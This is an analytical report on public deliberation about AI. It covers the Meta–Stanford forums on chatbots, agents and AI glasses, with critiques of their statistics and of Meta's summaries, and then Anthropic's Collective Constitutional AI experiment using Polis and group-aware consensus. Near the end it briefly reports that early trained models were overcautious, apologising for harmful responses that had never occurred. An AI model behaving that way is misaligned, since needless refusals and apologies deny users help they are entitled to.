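Stanford's table covers 36 items in four countries, or 144 comparisons. It marks an effect as significant when a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if the forum had changed nothing. Even if the forum had no effect, about seven of the 144 comparisons would pass that test by chance.

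| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Total | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at 5% | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 30 | 7.2 |
| Significant at 1% | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Significant at 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.1 |

Thirty effects is far more than the seven expected by chance, so the participants as a whole changed differently from the controls. About a quarter of the 30 could still be flukes, and the count does not show which ones.

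Researchers often correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when they run many tests. Stanford describes ordinary t-tests and mentions no correction. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, and here it would require a probability below about 0.035 per cent. At most four of the effects could meet that threshold, but Stanford reports only that their probabilities are below 0.1 per cent, so a reader can't tell how many would pass.

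The forum's most secure findings about opinion change are the two that were consistent across countries, because the four samples were separate. Relative to the control group, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries, and support for using them with notice and a right to delete rose in all four. Both effects were significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States. If the forum had no effect anywhere, any one proposal would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching significance in the same direction in at least three countries. The chance that at least one of the 36 proposals would do so is below 1 in 200, and two did.

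The question about how often a chatbot should identify itself does not belong in the table. It offered four choices rather than a 0 to 10 scale. Numbering the choices from 1 to 4 and counting "don't know" as 5 reproduces its published averages almost exactly. Such an average has no clear meaning, since a person who stops answering "don't know" appears to want more frequent notices. Two of the 30 significant effects, one in Spain and one in the United States, are for this question.

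The tests probably also make the results look more certain than they are. An ordinary t-test treats each person's answer as independent, but participants deliberated in 166 small groups, where one persuasive speaker could sway several people. Statisticians usually adjust for such groups, but the lab doesn't mention doing so in its description of the tests.

Discussion may also have changed views where the effect was not statistically significant. In the United States, effects of 0.42 and 0.44 points missed the 5 per cent threshold, while one of 0.51 passed. The comparison there could detect only fairly large changes, so the count of four may reflect the size of the American control group more than Americans' unwillingness to change their minds.

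Still, most of the estimated effects are modest, and in 122 of the 144 comparisons they were less than half a point on the scale. An ordinary survey would have shown much the same near-consensus against chatbot romance, for example. At least two-thirds of participants in each country wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship before they had read anything, and the only significant effect was a small decline in Germany.

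Stanford replies that unchanged opinions are also informative, because people kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. This is reasonable, since a company considering romantic chatbots might otherwise assume that opposition would fade once people understood the product. But the second survey came straight after the last plenary session, so it cannot show whether the changed or unchanged opinions lasted.

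### What averages hide

A group's average can stay the same while many of its members change their minds. If half of a group moves from 3 to 7 and the other half from 7 to 3, the average remains 5. Goyal and colleagues looked for this kind of movement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on whether the person in each pair of participants who supported a proposal more before the event still did afterwards. It equals 1 when every pair keeps its order, and it falls as more pairs swap.

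On 93 per cent of the 2023 forum's opinion questions, participants' views shifted relative to one another more than the controls' did. Discussion therefore affected individuals more widely than the small average effects suggest. This doesn't show that participants reasoned well, since careless answers at the end of a long weekend would also shift their relative positions.

Goyal and colleagues could not study what caused the changes in Meta's forum, because its transcripts do not match its survey questions closely enough. They instead studied *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 event with 617 participants from American colleges and universities, using a language model to classify 6,232 statements from the discussions. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal tended to move towards it, including members who had not spoken on the subject. The link was stronger when speakers justified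 their positions with examples or anecdotes, but new information did not strengthen it in the same way. The event had no control group, and Goyal and colleagues present these results as correlations.

People may change their views in similar ways without a group discussion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reused 34 of the forum's questions in an experiment with American adults. Some participants discussed one topic with a chatbot for about ten minutes on average, while a control group chatted with it about travel. Across the forum's questions, the first group's average changes resembled those of the American participants in 2023, and the control group's showed no such pattern.

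A ten-minute chat thus moved opinions in some of the same directions as a weekend of deliberation, though little can be inferred from this about the size of the shifts. The directions may have matched because both gave people facts and arguments they had not considered, or because the chatbots and the forum's briefing materials leaned the same way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into such materials and that no choice is free of bias.

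They also found that opinions spread out slightly after the chats but had drawn closer together in the deliberative polls. The forum's control group converged too, without meeting anyone, and Goyal and colleagues found that participants converged on some issues and moved apart on others, so the difference may not come from meeting people who disagree. The increase in spread after the chats was not significantly larger than in the travel group.

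### What participants learned

Participants answered five factual questions before and after the event, and the briefing materials contained all the answers. The largest gains were on the question of what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or present false statements as true. The share who answered it correctly rose from 40 to 60 per cent in Germany, 34 to 50 per cent in the United States, 29 to 46 per cent in Spain and 25 to 33 per cent in Brazil.

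After the weekend, however, fewer than half of the participants in each country could pick an accurate definition of how chatbots work. In Brazil the share fell from 38 to 37 per cent. Only 21 to 27 per cent of Brazilians, Spaniards and Americans knew what kind of data developers use to train language models, compared with 41 per cent of Germans. These gaps in knowledge matter most for proposals that depend on technical understanding. People can sensibly object to secret use of their conversations without knowing how training works, but they will find it harder to judge which sources a chatbot can reliably draw on.

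On the questions with a single correct answer, larger gains in correct answers came with larger drops in "don't know" responses. Stanford infers that people were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge rather than correcting mistaken beliefs. It published no control-group scores for these questions, so some of the gain may come from people looking up a term they had seen in the first survey.

### Did the event make people friendlier to AI?

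The share of participants who thought AI has a positive impact rose in every country:

| | US | Germany | Spain | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 49.8% | 56.4% | 65.8% | 77.6% |
| After the event | 54.4% | 61.0% | 74.6% | 81.7% |
| Rise in points | 4.6 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.1 |

Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said in Stanford's announcement that the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion in shaping public opinion". A sceptic might say that a company selling AI products paid for a weekend that made people like AI more. The obvious test is whether the control group also became more positive, but Stanford did not publish that group's answers to this question.

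The comparison with the control group is necessary because the controls' answers to other questions changed even though they did not attend the forum. In Brazil and Spain, controls became significantly more favourable to allowing romantic use, by about 0.4 points in each country. Attitudes to AI in general may have been changing in a similar way in late 2023.

Other evidence counts against a simple advertising effect. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 per cent in the United States and from 53 to 64 per cent in Spain. The share of participants who agreed that chatbots raise privacy concerns also rose in every country. On the proposals, participants turned against the secret use of personal data.

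But participants became less worried about some risks. In all four countries, fewer people believed after the forum that chatbots will make students lose the ability to think critically, and more thought chatbots will make people less lonely. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar product rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the surveys, and trying a chatbot may have made some people as much more positive about AI as the discussion did. Participants seem to have left the forum both more positive about AI and more aware of certain faults in it, but the published data can't show how much of the positive shift came from the event.

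### How Meta summarised the results

Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer, announced the findings in a post titled *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, which refers readers to Stanford's full report. The post is fair in linking people's openness to chatbots with their wish for transparency and control, but some of its specific claims are less accurate.

According to Meta's post, a majority thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations "as long as people are informed", and agreement rose because of the deliberations. A majority did hold this view, and support for the version with notice alone rose by about four points across the four countries combined. But Stanford asks readers to treat the countries as four separate deliberations, and support slipped in Brazil and Germany. Only Spain showed a significant effect compared with the control group.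 The version that gained support in every country also gave users the right to see and delete their history. Meta's wording leaves out that condition, the part of the proposal that would require a company to build something.

Meta's claim about human-like chatbots is correct, since a majority in each country accepted them as long as users were informed. Here too, the change compared with the control group was significant only in Spain.

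Meta's post does not mention that participants wanted to keep chatbots out of romance, although at least 73 per cent in every country supported that limit and a company that makes chatbots could act on it directly. Meta said its list contained only some of the takeaways, and Stanford's own opening list gives no results on specific proposals apart from a brief remark about offensive answers. Still, readers of Meta's post would learn that people accept human-like chatbots but not that they want a limit on what those chatbots do. Social Media Today based its list of top results on Meta's selection, so its readers who never opened the full report probably missed this result too.

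Meta's least accurate claim is that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5% on some questions". In Stanford's national results, the only change of 20.5 percentage points was in knowledge rather than perspective. The share of Germans who correctly defined a hallucination rose from 39.5 to 60.0 per cent. The largest national shift on a proposal was a rise of about 16 points in American opposition to using past conversations without telling the user. Some subgroups moved more. Young Brazilians' support for the same practice fell by about 30 points, for example, but none of the published subgroup figures is 20.5. Meta appears to have taken the number from the knowledge test.

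Broxmeyer adds that the changes were often "toward consensus". Participants did converge on some questions, but so did the control group.

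## What did the later forums on AI agents and wearables find?

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held three more forums with Meta, one in October 2024 and two in November 2025. In all three, participants wanted to know what an AI system is doing and to keep control over it. Americans and Indians differed much more on how far a device should be allowed to act on its own and who should make the rules for it than on these points.

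### October 2024: agents that remember and act

The 2023 forum was about chatbots. A year later, some people were using AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* of April 2025, participants in the new forum discussed how agents should offer proactive, personalised help, and how agents and users should interact. Meta also wanted to hear from the Global South, so the 887 participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Recruitment and deliberation were separate in each country, with fewer than 180 participants per country on average. Another 1,033 people formed the control group.

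Participants considered 19 proposals. Stanford CDDRL reports that they preferred agents that let users actively choose what the agent remembers over agents that remember by default or ask only once. They also wanted reminders that an agent can personalise its behaviour, clarifying questions before it produces anything, and some education for users beforehand. They were less comfortable with an agent completing tasks by itself if they could not see what it was doing. They accepted agents responding to emotional cues in a human-like way, but wanted users to know when this happens.

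Stanford and Meta describe the finding on memory slightly differently. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants support agents remembering past conversations "especially if" there are transparency and user controls. In Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, they support it "as long as" there are. Stanford's wording suggests that some people would accept memory without these safeguards. Meta's wording is stricter because it makes them a condition, although Meta's summary of the 2023 results left out the right to delete one's history.

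The clearest before-and-after figures from 2024 combine three questions about whether AI has a positive impact on participants' everyday life, work and personal life. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published them alongside later results from India:

| | Nigeria | Turkey | Saudi Arabia | India | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 77.2% | 76.0% | 75.5% | 71.3% | 62.7% |
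| After the event | 88.7% | 87.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% | 63.8% |

The rises in Nigeria, Turkey and India were larger than any in 2023, while South Africans' views hardly changed. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI also rose, from nearly 70 to 84 per cent. By the end, fewer participants thought that proactive agents are intrusive, but fewer also believed that AI will make people less lonely. That belief had become more common during the 2023 forum.

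According to Stanford CDDRL, participants and controls had similar demographics and attitudes to AI. However, its summary does not report how the controls changed, so, as in 2023, it is unclear how much of the new enthusiasm came from the event.

### November 2025: an industry-wide forum on agents

For the next forum, Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them also answered participants' questions.

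Participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks, but were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finalising an action. For example, an agent that needed approval could compare insurance policies and fill in the application, but the user would have to confirm the purchase. Participants also wanted to be told when they were dealing with an agent.

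Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also found that people in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones, as long as users supplied the cultural information themselves and the agent did not infer it from their location or language. For example, an agent planning a dinner would ask about dietary rules instead of guessing them from the user's address.

Neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's summary gives percentages for medical or financial tasks, or a comparison with a control group. "Caution" could therefore mean a narrow majority or near-unanimity. It is also unclear whether people became more open to risky tasks because of the discussion or because the question mentioned safeguards.

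The nearest published figures on money come from the separate forum on wearables that month, where the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked Americans whether they would share financial data to get help with investments or a tax return. After deliberation, their average willingness was about 4.5 in cities, 4.6 in suburbs and 3.1 in rural areas, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 10. Their average willingness to share preferences to get recommendations, such as for a holiday, was about 5.7 in cities and suburbs and 4.1 in rural areas. These answers also suggest more caution when money is involved, although they concern sharing data rather than letting an agent spend money.

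### A parallel survey by the Collective Intelligence Project

The Collective Intelligence Project asked more than a thousand people about AI agents in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. These settings included handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. Almost none had yet delegated financial tasks to AI.

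People in both the forum and the Global Dialogues wanted an agent to get the user's approval before it does anything important. In the Global Dialogues, 94 per cent of those who use AI daily for work also wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI were very important, and most held the builders primarily responsible, ahead of users and regulators.

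The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two exercises had been independent. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains that the project developed this round in close partnership with the industry-wide forum. The project also helped check the forum's briefing materials, so the two exercises may share assumptions about which risks matter and how to describe them. Its summary of the findings doesn't explain how it recruited the respondents. The survey shows that the preference for being asked can appear without a Stanford forum, but doesn't establish how common it is in any particular country.

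### November 2025: AI glasses

The wearables forum focused mainly on AI glasses, which can process and record the wearer's surroundings. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, from Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, puts attendance at 550, but the lab's two national reports count 319 Americans and 261 Indians, or 580 in total. Before the event, participants could question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials, and 85 per cent of the Indians and 57 per cent of the Americans did so.

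Stanford describes both groups as representative of the general population. That is hard to accept for India, because the event was in Hindi, which many Indians do not speak. About 45 per cent of the Indian participants were graduates, and only 18 per cent lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. Stanford also lists the group as 62 per cent male in one table and 62 per cent female in another.

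The table shows the percentage in favour of three ways the glasses could work, before and after the forum.

| Proposal | US | India |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide by themselves when to capture something | 18.2 → 16.0 | 52.5 → 39.4 |
| The glasses work out what to capture, but interrupt the wearer to ask permission | 41.3 → 46.0 | 70.1 → 76.1 |
| The wearer controls processing, and the glasses capture only on command | 72.5 → 85.5 | 81.0 → 81.2 |

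(In its text, the lab gives the final Indian figure for the first proposal as 29.4 per cent, but the table's 39.4 fits the fall of 13.1 points that it reports.)

American opposition to always-on capture rose from 55 to 73 per cent, partly because undecided people made up their minds. Participants worried about bystanders who had not agreed to be recorded, and about leaks of their own data. Some still thought automatic capture could be useful in emergencies or could help people with disabilities interpret their surroundings.

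Meta wanted to know how expectations of privacy would change as wearables became common, so participants also rated these proposals for a future ten years away in which many people wear AI glasses. The results were similar, with 83 per cent of Americans and 79 per cent of Indians still wanting the wearer in control. This is weak evidence of what people will want in ten years, since they may adjust to a common device in ways they cannot predict.

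Participants then rated different answers to the question of who should decide how people use the glasses. These are the percentages in favour after deliberation:

| Who should decide | Public places: US | India | Work and school: US | India | Private settings: US | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 67.9 | 71.4 | 49.4 | 61.0 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| The workplace or school | – | – | 80.4 | 79.6 | – | – |
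| Governments | 38.9 | 74.1 | 36.0 | 70.5 | 15.2 | 47.3 |
| Companies | 23.9 | 53.3 | 34.1 | 55.5 | 15.2 | 42.4 |
| The AI assistant | 19.6 | 50.0 | 18.7 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 41.5 |
| Nobody: there should be no rules | 24.3 | 37.0 | 17.4 | 36.8 | 45.4 | 47.1 |

The largest change in either country was in American support for letting workplaces and schools decide, which rose from 63 to 80 per cent, with the average rating up by 1.30 points. In India, average support fell by 1.12 points for letting the AI assistant decide in public places and by 1.27 points for always-on capture.

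These changes are harder to interpret than those of 2023 because the lab compared participants and controls only before the event and published no difference-in-differences. In that comparison, the two groups differed significantly on none of the proposals in India and on two in the United States, which is close to what chance would produce. Some German control ratings moved by about half a point in 2023, so changes of more than a point are probably not just background drift, but the half-point rise in Indian support for government rules in public could be.

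The share of American participants who could pick an accurate description of AI wearables rose from 46 per cent before the forum to 60 per cent after it. Among Indian participants, the share was 35 per cent before and 33 per cent after.

### What recurs and what varies

Across the four forums on AI since 2023, which covered nine countries, participants wanted notice of what an AI system is doing, a chance to consent, and control over it afterwards. In 2023, they wanted to be told that a chatbot uses past conversations and to be able to delete them. In the later forums, they wanted to choose what agents remember, approve agents' important actions, and decide when glasses record.

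Participants in both forums on agents favoured cultural tailoring. In its announcement about wearables, Stanford claims the same result for glasses and broad support for agents that respond to emotional cues, but the lab's two national reports contain no results on either subject. Both claims closely match findings that Stanford announced from the 2024 forum.

Before the 2025 discussions, 78 per cent of Indian participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, compared with 38 per cent of Americans. The American figure was 50 per cent in 2023, though from a different sample.

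Trust in governments and companies also varied. The Global Dialogues found relatively high trust in AI companies in Asia, at about one in three people, and lower confidence in governments. In the wearables forum, however, Indians were much more willing to let governments make rules for public places than companies. These findings may not conflict, because India is only one Asian country and people may want a government to regulate a product without trusting that government much.

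Meta reports that, after deliberation, Indian participants slightly preferred that governments, rather than individuals, decide how people use wearables in public. The gap was only 2.7 percentage points, too small to mean much with 261 participants. Before deliberation, individual choice had led by 8 points.

### Would nearly anyone agree?

Some of the recurring findings are of little use to a developer. People have no reason to disagree with a statement such as "I should control when AI is processing my environment", and 81 per cent of the Indian participants supported it before any discussion. Meta says it chooses forum topics that involve difficult trade-offs or on which many people are likely to differ, and this statement was a poor choice by that standard. Asking whether a human should step in when AI makes a mistake is also a poor question if it doesn't mention what the extra staff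 would cost.

The Indian answers also show signs of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Before the forum, 52.5 per cent of participants supported glasses that capture without the wearer's involvement, and 81.0 per cent supported glasses that capture only on command. These proposals contradict each other, but the percentages add up to 133.5, so at least a third of participants must have supported both. After the forum, the minimum overlap was still about a fifth. Among American participants, it was close to zero both before and after.

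Answers to the question of who should make the rules for public places followed a similar pattern. After deliberation, Indian participants supported an average of 2.9 of the five options, compared with 1.7 for Americans. Some combinations make sense, since a government can set limits within which people choose for themselves, but at least 11 per cent of the Indians wanted governments to decide and also wanted no rules.

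The higher Indian support for government rules may partly reflect a habit of agreeing, as Indian support for companies and the AI assistant was also much higher in every setting. This makes it risky to compare the two countries' percentages directly and hard to interpret complaints about the forum. For example, 51 per cent of Indians, but only 20 per cent of Americans, agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence opinions.

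Comparing answers within a country avoids much of this problem, because a person who agrees with everything raises each figure by about the same amount. In both countries, support for letting people decide for themselves was highest in private settings, lower in public and lowest at work or school. Most participants therefore gave personal freedom less weight where an employer or school has a recognised role, rather than endorsing it equally everywhere.

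Among American participants, 86 per cent wanted glasses that wait for a command, but only 46 per cent wanted glasses that work out what to capture and then ask permission. The second design would interrupt the wearer, and it would have to process the surroundings to determine when to ask. Just adding a permission prompt to an always-on device would therefore not satisfy most of the American participants.

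The most useful results for developers are those in which people had to choose between designs that could be built. Participants in 2024 favoured an active choice about memory over a default setting or a single request, and those in 2025 wanted agents to ask about their culture rather than infer it. The preference for agents that ask first is also more informative in the Global Dialogues, because the question mentioned slower performance. But people still did not have to say how much delay they would accept, or how many approval requests they would read before clicking "yes" automatically.

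## How did Anthropic train a model on principles written by the public?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a language model on the rules that won broad support. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. Meta's forums produced survey results for the company to interpret, whereas Anthropic's experiment used participants' own sentences, after some editing, to train a model. The result was a research model, so the experiment alone doesn't show whether any of the public's principles reached Anthropic's products.

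### Choosing 1,000 Americans

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The team relied on PureSpectrum's demographic categories, so it could not balance the sample by race. It had considered advertising on social media, or starting with groups such as Black in AI, but chose a national sample as a manageable first step.

Two multiple-choice questions screened out people who knew little about AI. To take part, people had to say that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, people were confused and submitted off-topic text.

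The screen probably selected people who were more interested in AI than the average American, and matching the sample on income or age doesn't correct for that. Huang and colleagues assumed the bias would be small because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. But hearing of a product is a much lower bar than both reading and talking about it within a few months.

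### Writing and voting on rules

Participants opened a web page headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", which told them they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. They voted on one short statement at a time in a modified version of Polis, choosing agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The delay reduced duplicate and nonsense entries.

Staff wrote 21 seed statements to give the first participants examples of usable rules. Seven drew on Anthropic's own constitution. Some of the others conflicted, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

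| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 |
| Statements they submitted | 1,127 |
| Votes they cast | 38,252 |
| Statements left after moderation | 275 |
| Distinct ideas in the selected statements | 95 |
| Principles in the public constitution | 75 |
| Principles in Anthropic's constitution | 58 |

(The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but these figures work out at 38. Dividing the votes by the number of submitted statements does give 34.)

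CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic. According to the October 2023 post by Huang and colleagues, CIP removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, along with those about product features rather than values. It rewrote others, for example turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users.

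About three-quarters of the statements were removed at this stage. Many were presumably duplicates or gibberish, but some removals were judgment calls. For example, CIP took out "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was true of the chatbot, but whether an AI should report its users is a question of values, and the public's answer would have been worth knowing.

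Huang and colleagues think the seed statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them. The published constitution suggests a larger influence, since nine of the 21 seeds reappear in it, alone or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's own constitution. Participants voted on every seed, and the other twelve fell short, but the staff's wording still appears in nine of the 75 principles and accounts for some of the overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's.

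### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis sorts participants by how they vote, without using their age, party or other background. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the calculation. It starts from a matrix, or table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" counts as +1, a "disagree" as −1 and a "pass" as 0. Few participants see every statement, so Polis fills each gap with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement. In this invented example, the filled-in values are in italics:

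| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | *+0.67* |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Carla | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dev | −1 | *−0.33* | 0 |

With 275 statements, each person's row is a point in a space of 275 dimensions. Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce these to two dimensions so the points can be plotted. This method finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. The two directions become the axes of a map on which people who vote alike appear close together. In the example, Ana and Ben would be on one side and Carla and Dev on the other.

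People who have voted on only a few statements end up near the centre of the map, because most of their row is averages. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.7. Polis drops anyone with fewer than seven votes.

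Polis then uses k-means clustering to divide the map into opinion groups. It picks a starting centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries this with two to five groups and keeps the number that makes the groups most compact and best separated. Anthropic's exercise produced two groups, with 708 and 386 people before the team removed invalid participants.

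Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, points out that the software can report only two to five groups. Polis would therefore have reported two groups even if everyone had belonged to a single loose cluster, so finding two groups does not show that Americans fall into two camps on AI.

The method also has technical weaknesses. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) notes that principal component analysis was not designed for binary data such as agree and disagree votes. Filling gaps with averages can also misplace people. In the example, Dev voted like Carla on the first statement, and Carla agreed with the second. But Polis fills in Dev's missing vote on the second as mild disagreement, because two of the three people who voted on it disagreed. Anthropic's participants filled at most about 14 per cent of their table,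 so most of the values behind the two groups were averages.

Gelauff adds that outsiders cannot use the votes alone to reproduce the groups Polis exports, because the software builds each new grouping on the previous one. He advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting closes. Huang and colleagues published their data and calculations, so others can test how much the two groups depend on these choices.

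### Group-aware consensus

The groups mattered because the team used them to choose statements. It ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. For a statement s, the paper defines it as:

**GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every group g**

P is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with the statement, and ∏ means that the probabilities for all the groups are multiplied together. According to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, P is estimated as the group's "agree" votes plus 1, divided by all its votes plus 2. If 9 out of 10 voters agree, P is 10/12, or 0.83. A statement without any votes gets 0.5. These additions make little difference once a statement has many votes. "Pass" counts as a vote, so it lowers the score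 as much as "disagree" does.

Suppose that one group has 600 members, another has 400, and everyone votes on three statements:

| Statement | Support in group of 600 | Support in group of 400 | Support overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 40% | 73% | 0.38 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Z | 58.3% | 87.5% | 70% | 0.51 |

X would beat Y in a simple majority vote, by 730 supporters to 700. Multiplying the groups' support rates puts Y ahead, because 0.70 × 0.70 is 0.49 and 0.95 × 0.40 is only 0.38. The Computational Democracy Project intends this result, because it wants even one small group to be able to keep a statement from scoring well if the group is united in opposition.

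Statements Y and Z have 700 supporters each, but Z scores higher despite being less popular in the larger group. For a given number of supporters, the product is highest when each group supplies half of them, here 350, so it favours statements that the smaller group likes more. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a similar example. The product also takes no account of how small a group is. If the groups had 950 and 50 members and the percentages for X and Y stayed the same, 92 per cent of people would support X, but it would still score lower than Y.

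Giving 50 people that much influence could be right if the rule affected them much more than everyone else. But Polis defines groups by voting pattern, so their members may not have a special stake in the outcome. Blair and colleagues propose replacing the single division into groups with an average over many possible divisions. In their tests, such measures were more robust than Polis's when votes were missing.

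*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI amounts to a kind of majority rule. This is not quite accurate, since X loses despite being the majority's choice. But the objection does hold for minorities that Polis fails to detect. If blind users were spread across both groups, for example, their opposition to a rule would barely lower its score in either.

### Where the team drew the line

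Statements in Anthropic's exercise scored from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then accepted the public's statements from the highest score down until they also contained 95 ideas. The last statement accepted scored 0.723, which corresponds to 85 per cent support in both groups. X, Y and Z would all have scored too low to be accepted.

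Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off because they knew that Anthropic's training method worked with a constitution of that length, and they did not want to risk a very different length. They acknowledge that no true reference point existed. The length of Anthropic's document therefore determined how popular a public statement had to be to be included.

Chance also affected which statements were included. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements received at most about 139 votes, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With so few votes, a score near the cut-off has a margin of error of about 0.1, and the median statement was only about 0.02 below the cut-off.

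### Turning statements into a constitution

Three people separately merged statements that expressed the same idea, then settled their differences by consensus. For instance, they combined three statements on racism, sexism and discrimination into one. They did not want an idea to gain weight just because several participants had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. The team acknowledged in the October 2023 post that keeping duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it was unsure it had made the right trade-off.

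The team then reworded each statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that...", the form Anthropic's training method uses. It tried to change as little as possible, but the new form can weaken a rule. One statement said that the AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. The resulting principle is to choose the response least likely to provide information without that confidence, so an unreliable answer can still be chosen if the other is even less reliable.

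About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid. It has no close match for Anthropic's principles about suitability for children or about not giving an impression of medical authority.

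Anthropic's constitution also has four principles against offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies, and the public's has none. Participants were given a seed statement in favour of respecting non-Western perspectives, but it was not included in the public's constitution. Only Americans voted, and Huang and colleagues say their sample does not represent other countries. The omission shows how such a vote can leave out a rule that protects foreigners.

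### What agreement leaves out

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. They scored each statement from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when "agree" and "disagree" votes are equal. The median score was 0.25, about what a statement gets when seven people in eight agree and the other disagrees. They suggest that public participation in AI "could potentially transcend partisan divides".

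Some of the principles people agreed on give a developer almost no guidance. The public constitution tells the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable", which few people would vote against. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that in online deliberation, a meaningful consensus needs high approval on issues that are important to the discussion, and that the most widely approved statements may be less relevant.

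The two opposing seed statements about the common good and individual liberty were both dropped because the opinion groups did not agree on them. They were among the few statements that required people to rank one value above another. A method that keeps only what both groups like will tend to drop such questions, but a model still has to handle them when a user's request brings two values into conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model and say that settling them will need much more human input.

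### How a model learns from written principles

Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, uses another language model instead of people to make some of the judgments about which response is better. This grader model receives a prompt, two possible responses and a principle, and picks the response that better fits the principle. Given the principle "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", it should pick the calmer response.

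The developer uses the judgments to train a preference model, which learns to predict the grader's choices and can score any response. The developer then adjusts the chatbot by trial and error over many prompts so that it produces responses that score highly. The chatbot therefore learns the principles through these scores and doesn't need to look them up when it answers.

Huang and colleagues trained two models of the same size as Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time. One used the public constitution, and the other, which they called the standard model, used Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the training text, the human ratings of helpfulness, the prompts and the number of training steps. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they were annoying to use. One answered "hey" by apologising for earlier harmful responses, although there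 had been none. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness.

A principle such as "the most good qualities" does not specify which qualities are good, so the grader has to judge that from what it learned in its own training. The participants had no part in that training.

Another problem was that both models trained on the same set of harmful prompts, for which the public's principles on accessibility, creativity or clear and concise answers were often irrelevant. For instance, when a prompt asks for help with a crime, the grader has little chance to reward good treatment of disabled users. The team called using the same prompts for both models "likely a mistake" that it noticed too late to correct.

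### How the two models compared

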